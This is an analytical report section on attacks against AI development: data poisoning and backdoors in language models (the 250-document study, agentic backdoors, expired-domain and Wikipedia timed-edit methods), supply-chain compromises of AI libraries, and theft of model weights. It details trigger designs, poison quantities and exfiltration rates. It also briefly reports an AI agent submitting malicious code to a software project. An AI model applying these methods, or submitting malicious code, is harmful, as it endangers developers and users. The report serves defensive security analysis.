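| Missing gradients in DeepSpeed | Entered September 2024, described April 2026 | Much of each batch ignored; misleading research comparisons | Results differed from those of other implementations |
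| Flash attention in bfloat16 | Reported from 2023, explained October 2025 | Failed training runs | Loss exploded |
| Anthropic's numerical serving bugs | Active from late August to 2–12 September 2025 | Wrong or missing words in some answers | User complaints |
| Faulty machines | Varied | Usually slight; one ruined model | Tests with known answers; sudden rises in loss |

Errors that did obvious damage were generally found quickly, and those that lasted for years were tolerable. DeepSpeed is an exception, because its bug ignored most of a batch, a serious error, and still went unreported for 19 months. Its users had no way to tell how much better their results should have been. How long an error lasts therefore seems to depend less on the damage it does than on whether somebody has a second result that should match.

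Years can also pass between finding an error, explaining it and fixing it. Users of flash attention noticed the failure immediately but waited more than two years for an explanation. Others had explained the NumPy problem long before PyTorch changed its default. But developers who can switch to a slower method that works don't have to wait for someone to find the cause, which limits the delay an attacker could cause this way.

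These cases are not enough to estimate the odds of surviving review used in the yardstick. They exclude errors that nobody has found, some of which may be older or more harmful than any in the table. They also exclude errors that a reviewer caught within an hour, because hardly anyone writes about those. Suppose reviewers catch 990 of every 1,000 faulty changes on the first day and the other ten last three years. The published cases would then suggest that numerical errors last for years, even though 99% lasted less than a day.

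An attacker could also design an error to last, by keeping its effect smaller than the normal variation between runs or by confining it to particular conditions, as fast16 did. But a planted error, unlike an accidental one, has to achieve something. The averaging mistake survived for at least three years in one of the most popular libraries in the field, yet a rival who had planted it would have gained very little.

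Backdoors hardly affect ordinary performance, so they mostly avoid the trade-off between having a large effect and going undetected, but they don't look like honest mistakes. Hugging Face treated its averaging error as a poor default, and nobody had reason to look for a culprit. Anyone who came across the code for a backdoor would probably ask who wrote it.

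## Data poisoning

An attacker can also plant a backdoor through a model's training data, which leaves no altered code for a reviewer to find. Developers of large models gather much of their data from the public web, where anyone can publish. But the attacker's text or images still have to get into the collection, and enough of them must reach the model to change what it learns.

### Expired domains and timed edits

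Some image datasets list web addresses and captions instead of storing the images. Anyone training on one has to download the images from their original sites, often years after the dataset came out. By then some owners have let their domain names expire, and whoever buys an expired domain can put a different image at the old address. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, calculated that an attacker could use this method to control at least 0.01% of the about 400 million captioned images in LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000 images, for $60 a year.

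An attacker might need far fewer images. The researchers replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, 0.00025% of the total, and trained a model on it. The model misclassified a chosen picture in the intended way 60% of the time.

The paper's other method targets Wikipedia. Developers use periodic snapshots of the site instead of the live version. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but the snapshot process copies articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could edit an article just before it is copied. The edit would stay in the snapshot even after a volunteer removed it from the site.

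These findings are now partly out of date. Six of the ten datasets in the study have since gained checks that reveal whether a file has changed, although three large datasets released in 2023, after the paper first appeared, had none. Expired domains also matter less for language models, because their developers rely heavily on Common Crawl, an archive that stores copies of web pages. Buying a domain after the archive has copied its pages does not alter those copies. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open collection of training text, and Wikipedia only 0.067%.

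Carlini and colleagues found no sign that anyone had used expired domains to poison a dataset. In the two collections they checked, only one domain had both a new owner and different pictures, and that owner was just showing advertisements.

### The 250-document study

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that an attacker needs roughly the same number of poisoned samples regardless of how much text a model trains on. Researchers had assumed that the attacker would need a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison because they train on more text. For the October 2025 study, a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. The largest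 models were trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), about 20 for each weight.

The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a fixed string of characters that served as the trigger, and then several hundred randomly chosen tokens. They wanted the model to write normally until it saw the trigger, and then produce gibberish.

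The researchers judged success by perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, and regarded an increase of more than 50 as a noticeable breakdown. The increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack did not work with 100.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so their share of the largest model's training text was

(250 × 1,680) / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016 = 0.00016%

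or about one token in 620,000. For the 600-million-weight model, which normally trained on 12 billion tokens, the same documents made up 0.0035%. That share is about 22 times as large, yet the effect was much the same. If the attacker had needed 0.1% of the data, a proportion that earlier research had used, poisoning the largest model would have taken about 155,000 documents.

The likely explanation is that larger models learn more from each example, which roughly cancels out the dilution. Souly and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they fine-tuned an existing 8-billion-weight model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. For a given number of poisoned examples, increasing the clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

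Dilution can still matter when the number of poisoned examples is near the minimum needed. In another fine-tuning experiment, *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) found that 500 poisoned examples among 100,000 clean ones gave a model a planted habit of answering in German, but 400 did not. With 1,500 poisoned examples, the model acquired the habit even when there were 400,000 clean ones.

### Why image classifiers gave a different answer

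Rahaman and colleagues are much more pessimistic about an attacker's chances. To justify code that amplifies poisoned images, they argue that a backdoor normally requires poisoning 5% to 10% of the data, while real attackers control less than 0.1%. They cite Carlini and colleagues for the 0.1% figure. But Carlini and colleagues concluded that such small shares were often enough, and that $1,000 would buy more than 0.1% of several older datasets.

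Their own results do support the claim for small image classifiers. Without the amplifying code, a visible trigger worked 62% of the time on CIFAR-10 when 5% of the images were poisoned, but only 0.9% of the time when 0.5% were. The table compares this with the other experiments. The ImageNet count is correct only if they used the full dataset.

| Task | Poisoned examples | Share of data | Result |
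|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying CIFAR-10 images, visible trigger | 250 images | 0.5% | Backdoor worked 0.9% of the time |
| Classifying ImageNet images, visible trigger | About 6,500 images | 0.5% | Backdoor worked 0.7% of the time |
| Matching LAION-400M images with captions | 1,000 images | 0.00025% | One chosen picture misclassified 60% of the time |
| Writing text, 13-billion-weight model | 250 documents | 0.00016% | Gibberish after the trigger |

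Part of the disagreement comes from measuring poison as a share of the training data, because a share that is too little in a small dataset can be more than enough in a large one. On CIFAR-10, 0.1% is 50 images. In the largest language model's training text, 0.1% is 260 million tokens, about 600 times what the attack needed.

The number of examples doesn't explain everything either, since poisoning worked with 250 documents but not with 250 images. One reason may be that the tasks differ. A photograph of a dog with a small pattern in the corner still looks like a dog, and thousands of clean images teach the classifier to label it a dog. The language model had little to unlearn, because the trigger was presumably rare or absent in the rest of its training text. Each poisoned document also gave the model several hundred tokens of gibberish to learn from, whereas each poisoned image gave the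 classifier only one label.

The models also differ in size. The classifier had about 11 million weights, and even the smallest language model had more than 50 times as many. No experiment has separated these explanations. The LAION result shows that a tiny share of poisoned data can affect image models too, but that attack only had to change the answer for one picture, which is easier than making a backdoor work on any picture with the trigger. The claim by Rahaman and colleagues is plausible for small classifiers, but it is a poor guide to the pre-training of large language models.

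### From a web page to the training set

Souly and colleagues put their documents directly into the training data. A real attacker has to get them past the software that collects and filters web pages. Graf and colleagues estimated the odds for an attacker who posts automated comments on other people's sites. They found comments on 3.4% of a sample of pages from Common Crawl. When they replaced these with poisoned text in their own copies, 71.9% of the comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of those survived the filters used for Dolma 3:

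0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the data. By the same estimates, they would need to try about 6,300 if they chose only pages with comments. Automated posting could handle either number, but the researchers did not post anything on live sites, where moderators and spam filters would presumably stop many of the comments.

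Removing duplicate documents made no difference, probably because the filter compared whole pages and each comment was only a small part of one. Having a language model rephrase web text before training on it, as some developers do, was more effective. In tests by Graf and colleagues, rephrasing removed the gibberish needed for the kind of attack in the 250-document study, but about two-thirds of the false claims in another type of poison survived.

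An attacker might need to poison only Wikipedia. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that timed edits could alter 6.5% of its text, and equate this with 0.27% of an earlier version of Dolma. The 0.27% figure seems too high, because it implies that Wikipedia made up about 4% of the collection. If Wikipedia's share is closer to 0.067%, as it is by document count in Dolma 3, the attacker would control about 0.004% of the collection, which is still more than 20 times the share that poisoned the largest model.

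Filters that look for poison directly have trouble detecting such small amounts. Rahaman and colleagues tried two on CIFAR-10, and both identified at least 96% of the poisoned images when these made up 2.5% of the data, but almost none at 0.5%. *TraceGuard* (2026), a filter for multimodal training data, caught every example of one attack that had poisoned a quarter of the data, but it also discarded a third of the clean examples.

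### Survival through post-training

The 250-document study did not include post-training, so it does not show whether the backdoor would reach a finished assistant. In a related test by Souly and colleagues, a trigger made the model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

Other experiments have given mixed results. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) summarizes one in which researchers poisoned 0.1% of the pre-training data with four aims. Attacks meant to produce gibberish, instil false beliefs or steal prompts still had measurable effects after supervised fine-tuning and preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers. The fourth attack, meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, persisted less well.

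In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean preference training disabled a backdoor that an attacker had planted during fine-tuning. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) studied models that an attacker had backdoored before the developer trained them further. The developer's clean fine-tuning cut the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 40% in a 7-billion-parameter model and to 49% in a smaller one. After reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, the rates were slightly higher, at 44% and 55%. A version of the backdoor designed to persist still worked 81% and 74% of the time.

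Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, came closest to testing whether an outsider could plant a complex backdoor. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of text, of which 0.1% was poison. They then used clean data to turn the models into agents, which carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. The backdoor was supposed to make the agent run the attacker's command when the trigger appeared.

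The backdoor survived fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. When the trigger was ordinary-looking text in the user's own request, the largest agent produced the command for 92.7% of prompts and the smallest for 13.1%. When the trigger was a rare string in other material given to the agent, the largest agent's rate was 10.5%. These figures overstate the risk from a single attempt, because a prompt counted as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command. If the attempts were independent, an 8% chance on each would be enough to reach 93%.

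The amount of poison is a bigger obstacle. Judging by document sizes in a smaller test, 0.1% of the data was about 500,000 documents, or 2,000 times as many as the gibberish attack needed. By the estimate for web comments above, an attacker would have to try nearly 400 million pages to place that many. With only 2,500 documents, the rare-string trigger worked on 1.4% of prompts in a single run. Hu and colleagues did not report a similar test of the more effective trigger, which might need far fewer than 500,000.

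They expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable, because success increased with model size. Graf and colleagues' results suggest otherwise. Their attack poisoned 0.1% of the data to make models favour one company over a competitor, and it shifted preferences by about 19 percentage points in both their smallest model (65 million weights) and their largest (1.3 billion). After clean fine-tuning, 7.4 points of the shift remained in the smallest model but only 2.6 in the largest.

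Both trends could be real, because a lasting preference and a response to a trigger are different behaviours. Fine-tuning may correct the preference but never include the trigger. Neither experiment used a model with more than 4 billion weights, and the agent backdoor always produced the same command. It is unknown whether a backdoor that adapts to its circumstances would survive in a frontier model.

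### What the attacker gets for the effort

Data poisoning is easy for an outsider to attempt. A few hundred documents can plant a simple backdoor, and the attacker can publish them without breaking into a lab's systems or persuading anyone to accept code. It is also fairly easy to deny. Poisoned text may pass for spam, and someone who finds it may be unable to tell who wrote it or whether they were targeting a model. Text that directs agents to a particular server is harder to explain away, since somebody must have set up the server.

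The backdoor that needs the fewest documents makes a model write gibberish. It is also worth the least, because few attackers would profit from that. Poisoning on this scale would not delay a competitor either. After pre-training, the poisoned models that Hu and colleagues trained scored within one point of a clean model on general tests.

The attacker also has little control over what happens after publication. They cannot choose which laboratory collects the documents, and the text could end up in several companies' models or in none. If the trigger does nothing in a new model, they will not know whether a filter removed the poison, post-training erased it, or the laboratory never collected it.

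## Compromised release pipelines

Taking over a release pipeline is more direct than posting poisoned text and hoping the right laboratory collects it, because the victims' computers download and run the altered code. Attackers have gained this kind of access to AI software several times since 2022, but in every publicly known case they used it for something other than tampering with numerics.

### torchtriton and Ultralytics

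The earliest of these incidents involved the software closest to the arithmetic of training. Triton is a compiler that developers use to write GPU kernels, and in 2022 PyTorch distributed its own copy under the name torchtriton. That December, someone uploaded a different package with the same name to PyPI, the public registry from which most Python developers install software. Developers who installed the nightly version of PyTorch (a daily test build) on Linux received the uploaded package, because the installer gave PyPI priority over PyTorch's own server. The uploaded package had over 2,300 downloads.

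According to PyTorch, the package contained a program that collected login keys, environment variables (settings that often include passwords) and up to 1,000 files from the user's home directory, then sent them to an outside server. The package affected installations from 25 December until 30 December, when PyTorch learned about it. The stable version was not affected. The program ran only when a user's code loaded Triton, which PyTorch did not do by default, so victims were probably far fewer than downloads.

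Whoever did this had replaced the software that generates kernels, and could have changed a calculation instead of copying files. This would have been a poor opportunity to tamper with training, though, because few people would start a long and expensive run on a daily test build. The motive is also in doubt, because the package's creator denied any malicious intent and claimed to have deleted the data, according to the cloud security company Wiz (2022). If that is true, the creator only needed to prove that the method worked, and copying other people's files proved it immediately.

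The attack on Ultralytics, a popular library for training and running image-recognition models, had a plainer motive, which was to mine cryptocurrency on victims' computers. *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* (Schulz, Tracey and colleagues, 2024) describes how an attacker got into the project's automated build system in December 2024 and added a mining program. The first infected version was available for about 12 hours and 24 minutes, based on the times in Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack*. The release meant to fix the problem was also infected and was available for an hour.

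Two days later the attacker published two more versions. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) attributes these to an old publishing token that still worked. PyPI could distinguish the two rounds because the project's build system left a public record of each release it made, and the later two had none.

Mining is easy to notice because it uses a lot of processing power. Gooding (2024), in *Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning*, mentions a user whose processor was running at 100%, but she traces the discovery of the compromise to reports that the code on PyPI differed from the code on GitHub, where the project keeps its source. That comparison would also have exposed a numerical change.

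### LiteLLM in March 2026

LiteLLM is a gateway that lets an application use models from many companies through a single interface. It has no part in the arithmetic of training, but it handles the keys that customers use to pay for AI services. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of it on PyPI. (At least one research paper from 2026 wrongly dates this compromise to 2024.)

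Dholakia and Jaff (2026) explain in *Security Townhall Updates* that LiteLLM's build system always ran the latest version of Trivy, a program that scans software for security weaknesses. When the build system ran a compromised version, Trivy could read LiteLLM's publishing credentials, which were stored in the same environment. The attackers then uploaded their own packages directly to PyPI, without needing to break into LiteLLM's source code.

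The malware collected login keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, and sent them to a server with a name resembling LiteLLM's. It also tried to spread through any computing cluster it could reach and install a lasting backdoor on each machine. An engineer at FutureSearch, an AI research company, noticed the malware when it crashed their computer. A bug made each copy of the malware start another until the machine was overloaded, according to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026). The engineer had not chosen to install LiteLLM, which came as a component of another tool.

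The crash probably led to an earlier discovery, but Trend Micro, a security company, is too pessimistic in arguing that nobody would have noticed if the attackers had written better code. PyPI received 13 reports from users, and the next malicious version of LiteLLM could be detected without a crash.

Accounts of the scale differ. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the packages were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes, with more than 119,000 downloads. Willison's *LiteLLM Hack* (2026) cites Daniel Hnyk's estimate of 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. The two download counts work out to about 780 and 1,020 a minute, so the main difference is in how long the packages were available. PyPI is the better authority on that because it runs the registry. Neither count gives the number of victims, because automated systems often download the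 same package many times.

In any case, the attackers stole a lot of data. In August, the security company Hudson Rock analyzed a stolen 153-gigabyte archive and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Amazon's cloud business, Samsung and Cisco, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). Some of this data may have come from elsewhere in the same campaign. SOCRadar, another security company, maintains that the exposure began before the malicious packages appeared on PyPI.

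Attackers can also use stolen credentials in their next attack, whereas changing a gradient gives them nothing comparable to reuse. LiteLLM was compromised after Trivy, and PyPI reports that the attackers used credentials exposed through Trivy to publish a malicious version of another package, telnyx. It describes a cycle in which they steal publishing tokens from developers' machines and use them to infect more packages, which yield more tokens. A researcher quoted in ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* thinks the group responsible, known as TeamPCP, deliberately picked tools that run close to valuable secrets.

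### LiteLLM in October 2026

After March, LiteLLM began signing its packages and allowed only an account tied to a particular laptop in its office to approve releases. But LiteLLM (2026) acknowledged that on 21 October 2026 its own pipeline "built, signed and published" a malicious version.

The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026), which draws on the company's investigation, traces the attack to May, when an employee accidentally published the master key to an internal system for running AI agents. The team noticed and removed the file but never cancelled the key. On 10 October, an attacker used it to obtain a GitHub token belonging to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub account, and then took tokens from two engineers. Earlier reports, published before the investigation was complete, said that the tokens came from logs and that the attacker had probably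 exploited a software vulnerability.

The company had also relaxed its approval rule that week to publish fixes more often. Any engineer could now start a release, and any other engineer could approve it. The attacker redirected the pipeline to a copy of the project with an almost identical name, then started a release with the first engineer's token and approved it with the second's.

IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* notes that the official source code for the version was clean, so reviewing it would have revealed nothing wrong. The package also carried a genuine signature, but a signature only shows which pipeline produced a package. It doesn't help if an attacker controls that pipeline.

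The payload again collected credentials, this time including login files for AI coding tools. It ran whenever Python started, even if the application never used LiteLLM. A separate component checked hourly for more code to download and run, according to TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* (2026). This gave the attacker general control over an infected machine and let them decide later what to do with it.

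PyPI carried the malicious version from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC, and the copies on Docker Hub, a registry of ready-made software images, stayed up until 14:20. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) cites Wiz's estimate of about 49,000 downloads from PyPI. It also reports that within about four and a half hours, the attacker was trying stolen Amazon cloud credentials to find out which AI models they could use at the victims' expense.

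### The slower route through XZ Utils

Unlike the LiteLLM attackers, who used other people's credentials, the attacker who compromised XZ Utils earned their own. XZ Utils is a compression library included in most versions of Linux. A person or group using the name Jia Tan began contributing to the project in 2021, gradually won the trust of its maintainer, an unpaid volunteer, and gained the right to publish releases. In February and March 2024 they released two versions containing a backdoor that would have let anyone with the matching secret key run commands on affected servers.

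The backdoor's author hid it inside a binary archive, which, as PyPI points out, neither people nor software tools can easily review. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, was measuring the performance of a test system when he noticed that remote logins were taking about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to XZ Utils and announced the backdoor on 29 March, about five weeks after the first infected release. Most widely used stable versions of Linux had not yet adopted an infected release.

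Wiz's *Ultralytics AI Library Hacked via GitHub for Cryptomining* compares the XZ attacker to an insider, because the attacker already had permission to change the code. The XZ attack is the closest precedent for an outsider who wants to place a numerical change in a shared framework and keep it there. The same approach would have taken such an attacker more than two years for a single chance, with no assurance that the target laboratory would be using the altered function by then.

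Freund's discovery suggests that attacks are especially likely to be noticed if they slow training, as some of the experimental backdoors and leaks did. Quiet sabotage need not slow training, and some forms of it, such as coarser rounding, might make it faster.

The XZ attacker was far more patient than the other attackers, and very likely better funded, but still chose a payload that gave general access. Such a backdoor works on any server with the affected software, whatever the server is for, so the attacker could wait to see where it spread before choosing a target.

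### PyTorch's build machines and a refused contribution

Attackers may already have had a chance to compromise PyTorch itself. In 2023 and early 2024, security researchers including John Stawinski and Adnan Khan showed that an outsider could take control of machines that PyTorch used to build and test its code. SecurityWeek reports that this could have let an attacker insert malicious code into the PyTorch repository. An attacker could also have stolen the project's secrets or uploaded malicious releases, according to Techzine's *Critical supply chain attack possible via PyTorch*.

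The researchers reported the weakness instead of exploiting it, and no attacker is known to have used it before they did so. Their work shows that gaining access to a major framework did not always require years of contributions or a state's resources. They did not test the later stages of a numerical attack.

AI may make the slower route easier. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, reported that an AI agent had offered malicious code to a real software project, whose maintainer refused it. An agent can write a plausible contribution quickly, and an attacker could run many agents under different names. One refusal doesn't show how often other attempts would succeed, but it suggests that writing the code is easier than getting it accepted. The XZ attacker spent most of their time earning trust, and a maintainer who receives a flood of contributions from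 strangers may become slower to trust them.

### From release to discovery

| Incident | Payload | From release to removal or public discovery | What gave it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| torchtriton, 2022 | Theft of files and keys | About 5 days | PyTorch did not explain |
| Ultralytics, 2024 (first version) | Cryptocurrency mining | 12 hours 24 minutes | Code on PyPI and GitHub did not match; high processor use |
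| XZ Utils, 2024 | Remote access to servers | About 5 weeks | Logins took half a second longer |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Theft of credentials, lasting backdoor | 2 hours 32 minutes | A machine crashed |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Theft of credentials, remote control | 1 hour 44 minutes on PyPI | Security researchers examined the new release |

The three registry attacks since 2024 ended within hours, partly because security companies now examine new releases of popular packages as they appear. TecnoAndroid reports that several companies identified the October 2026 attack within six minutes of publication. A researcher at the security company Upwind reported it 27 minutes after the release.

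These checks look for signs of malware, such as code that searches for passwords or contacts an unfamiliar server. An incorrect calculation does neither. An ordinary bug in LiteLLM illustrates the difference. In July 2026 it disrupted the reuse of earlier work in some customers' requests, doubling or tripling the affected teams' daily spending. The answers were still correct, so the only symptoms were the bill and a statistic that few people watch. The company released a fix on 10 July, six days after the problem began.

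### Why the known payloads were not numerical

Four of the five attackers took credentials, files or general access, and the fifth took computing power. This is reasonable evidence that most people who compromise AI software want something they can use or sell straight away. It is weaker evidence about how they regard numerical sabotage, because only torchtriton and Ultralytics are used to train models. LiteLLM's attackers could not have corrupted a gradient by altering the gateway's own functions. Their choice of target is more informative than their choice of payload, since they might have gone after a training library with similar effort.

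The short life of a malicious release also favours theft. Suppose a laboratory installs the latest version of a package once a week, at a random time. The chance that it does so during a window of 2 hours and 32 minutes is

2.53 / 168 ≈ 0.015

or 1.5%. A laboratory that fixes its versions in advance and waits before updating would be safer still. For an attacker with one laboratory in mind, those are very poor odds. A thief doesn't care which 1.5% of users install the package that afternoon. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations simply fetched the newest version, and Hnyk found that 88% of the packages that depended on LiteLLM did not restrict its version in a way that would have kept the malicious ones out.

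Even a laboratory that installed an altered framework would probably hear about it the same day. It could replace the software and return to an earlier checkpoint, losing a few hours of training. If the altered framework stole passwords, replacing it would not be enough, and the laboratory would have to change every password the attacker might have seen.

General access may also be the first step of a numerical attack. Someone who wants to sabotage a particular laboratory could steal an engineer's credentials through a compromised package, then alter the laboratory's private training scripts. Anyone examining the package would probably take this for ordinary credential theft. It would also solve the problem of reach, because the attacker could see which code the laboratory was running. There is no public report of such an attack, but a successful one might have gone unreported.

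The larger difficulty is that loud payloads are the ones people find. Suppose that a third of all compromises carried a numerical payload, and that investigators discovered 10% of those and 80% of the rest. About 6% of the known cases would then be numerical:

(1/3 × 0.1) / (1/3 × 0.1 + 2/3 × 0.8) ≈ 0.06

The chance of seeing none among five known cases would be about 74%. The real proportion is probably much lower than a third, because most attackers would gain little, but five incidents are too few to establish that.

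This bias is weaker for attacks that upload a tampered package than for those that change the public source code. A package that does not match its public source is suspicious whatever it contains, and users caught the first compromised Ultralytics release by noticing such a mismatch. After the March attack, LiteLLM compared more than 30 of its earlier releases with the source code and found that they all matched. A numerical change uploaded with a stolen token would have failed the same comparison. If undiscovered numerical sabotage exists in shared AI software, it more likely entered as an ordinary contribution that a maintainer read and accepted.

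## Theft of model weights

The passwords and cloud keys that LiteLLM's attackers collected are mainly useful for the access they give. In an AI laboratory, the most valuable thing an attacker could reach with them is probably the weights of a finished model. A thief who copies the weights can use the model immediately, without paying for its training and without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

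### What the thief gains

The standard analysis of this threat is *Securing AI Model Weights*, by RAND (2024). It cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To run a stolen model, a thief needs only suitable computers and the model's architecture (the arrangement of its layers), and may be able to infer the architecture from the weights. RAND put the cost of running a model at less than $0.005 per thousand tokens. The report converts this to about $0.0065 per word, but that should be per thousand words. At $0.005 per thousand tokens, the $78 million spent on training GPT-4 would pay for 15.6 trillion tokens of output.

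A stolen model loses value fairly quickly. According to RAND's 2026 report on algorithmic insights (the methods and know-how behind AI progress), the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that trend continued and computing prices stayed the same, a competent developer could match a $78 million model for about $10 million two years later. The thief also gets no later versions without breaking in again. Theft is therefore most attractive to someone who can take the newest model and use it soon.

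A developer can't undo the theft of its model weights, whereas it can respond to sabotage it discovers by going back to an earlier checkpoint. After a theft, it can only try to prevent the next one.

### Five levels of security

RAND's researchers interviewed about 30 specialists and identified 38 ways to steal model weights, in nine groups. Most have little to do with AI. They include exploiting unpatched software, using stolen passwords, bribery, planting hidden devices and armed break-ins. The list also includes tampering with machine learning software and with other code that a laboratory builds into its own, so altering a training framework is one possible way to steal the weights.

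RAND then defined five security levels, each intended to stop a more capable class of attacker.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Size of their operation | Examples of added protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login, access logs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, monitoring of copies |
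| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources but real access | Software that restricts copying, approval by more than one person |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Output limits built into hardware, four independent layers of security |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

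The full budget of a level 4 attacker is about an eighth of what GPT-4 reportedly cost to train. The theft may cost a state much less than that, because it can reuse tools and infrastructure it has already paid for.

The levels are expert estimates, and nobody has tested them by measuring how often attacks succeed. The specialists largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but disagreed sharply about levels 4 and 5. Some thought that level 3 would be enough against anyone, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND says that a system at any of the first four levels can "likely" stop the relevant attackers, but for level 5 it says only that someone "could plausibly" claim this.

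In 2024 RAND considered level 5 not yet achievable. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the first revision of a standard for reaching it. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that developers could now use proven technology to build level 5 facilities for running finished models. These would use data diodes, which let information through in only one direction. But RAND still recommends detailed design work and prototypes, so this defence does not yet exist. The facilities' limited connections and fixed software might suit a finished model in a government office, but would make it hard to train a new model, because engineers keep changing the training code.

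Laboratories claim less than this. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists weight security as a common component of 12 companies' policies. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the stricter protections the company adopted when it released Claude Opus 4. Its policy at the time aimed to stop most attackers, but excluded state-sponsored programmes that specifically targeted the company. This is closest to RAND's level 3, which has a similar name.

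According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on Anthropic's 2026 policy, the company now requires protection against insiders and recommends RAND's security level 4 for the industry, which doesn't imply that Anthropic has reached that level itself. Another commentary, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, puts the leading companies at roughly level 3. That is plausible, but it is an outsider's judgement, not an audit result. Anthropic has removed some details from the public version of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* to avoid helping attackers, which is sensible but makes its security harder to check.

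### How long a copy takes

Unlike a password, the weights of a large model take up a lot of space. Suppose a model has one trillion weights and stores each in one byte. The whole model is then one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. The time needed to copy it depends on how fast data can leave the building:

- at 1 gigabit per second, 8,000,000,000,000 / 1,000,000,000 = 8,000 seconds, or about 2 hours 13 minutes
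- at 1 megabit per second, 8,000,000,000,000 / 1,000,000 = 8,000,000 seconds, or about 93 days

The thief could finish overnight at the faster rate, but at the slower one the transfer would have to go unnoticed for three months, and the laboratory might have a better model by then. Rounding the weights to four bits first would halve both times, though it usually makes the model somewhat worse. A thief could also carry the weights out on a portable drive, so limits on outbound traffic are of little use without physical security.

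RAND's level 4 calls for hardware to enforce these limits, so an intruder who controls the software cannot simply lift them. The specialists argued heatedly about this measure. Some considered it very effective and easy to live with, while others thought it would seriously disrupt legitimate work without stopping thieves.

The outbound bandwidth a laboratory needs may depend on what the model is doing. If a token takes up about four bytes, 1 megabit per second is enough for roughly 31,000 tokens per second. That would be ample for a model still in training, with no customers, provided the laboratory keeps its checkpoints inside the protected network. A service that sends 50 tokens per second to each of a million users needs 1.6 gigabits per second. A thief who used all of that capacity could copy a terabyte of weights in 83 minutes.

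Limits on outbound data hardly affect an attacker who wants to change the numerics, because the attacker has to get malicious code into the cluster but doesn't need to send much data out. Fast16's added function and its settings total 1,274 bytes, which would pass through a 1-megabit connection in about a hundredth of a second. Once inside, such code can alter the weights, and the laboratory may later release the altered model itself. Strong protection against theft could therefore make sabotage relatively more attractive, though the limits may still prevent the saboteur from learning how the training run is going.

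Some of RAND's other measures would help against both threats. Level 3 calls for frequently comparing the laboratory's systems with a known good configuration, and level 4 strictly limits which programs can run. These measures could expose an altered framework or keep it out, although RAND did not set out to protect models from tampering. They would be less useful if the laboratory had already accepted the altered version as the good one.

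Policy proposals have begun to treat weight theft and tampering together. Anthropic (2026) suggests a legal definition of "critical safety incident" that covers both the theft of a model's weights and their deliberate, malicious modification. Numerical sabotage would fit this definition awkwardly, because the attacker changes the code and the laboratory's own training run then changes the weights.

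### Leaks, spying and break-ins

RAND counts one case, or arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The two are Meta's LLaMA, which appeared online in March 2023, and a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024. Meta had already given its weights to approved researchers, and Mistral had given its weights to early customers. The leaks show how hard it is to control copies held by other organizations, but neither involved a break-in at a laboratory.

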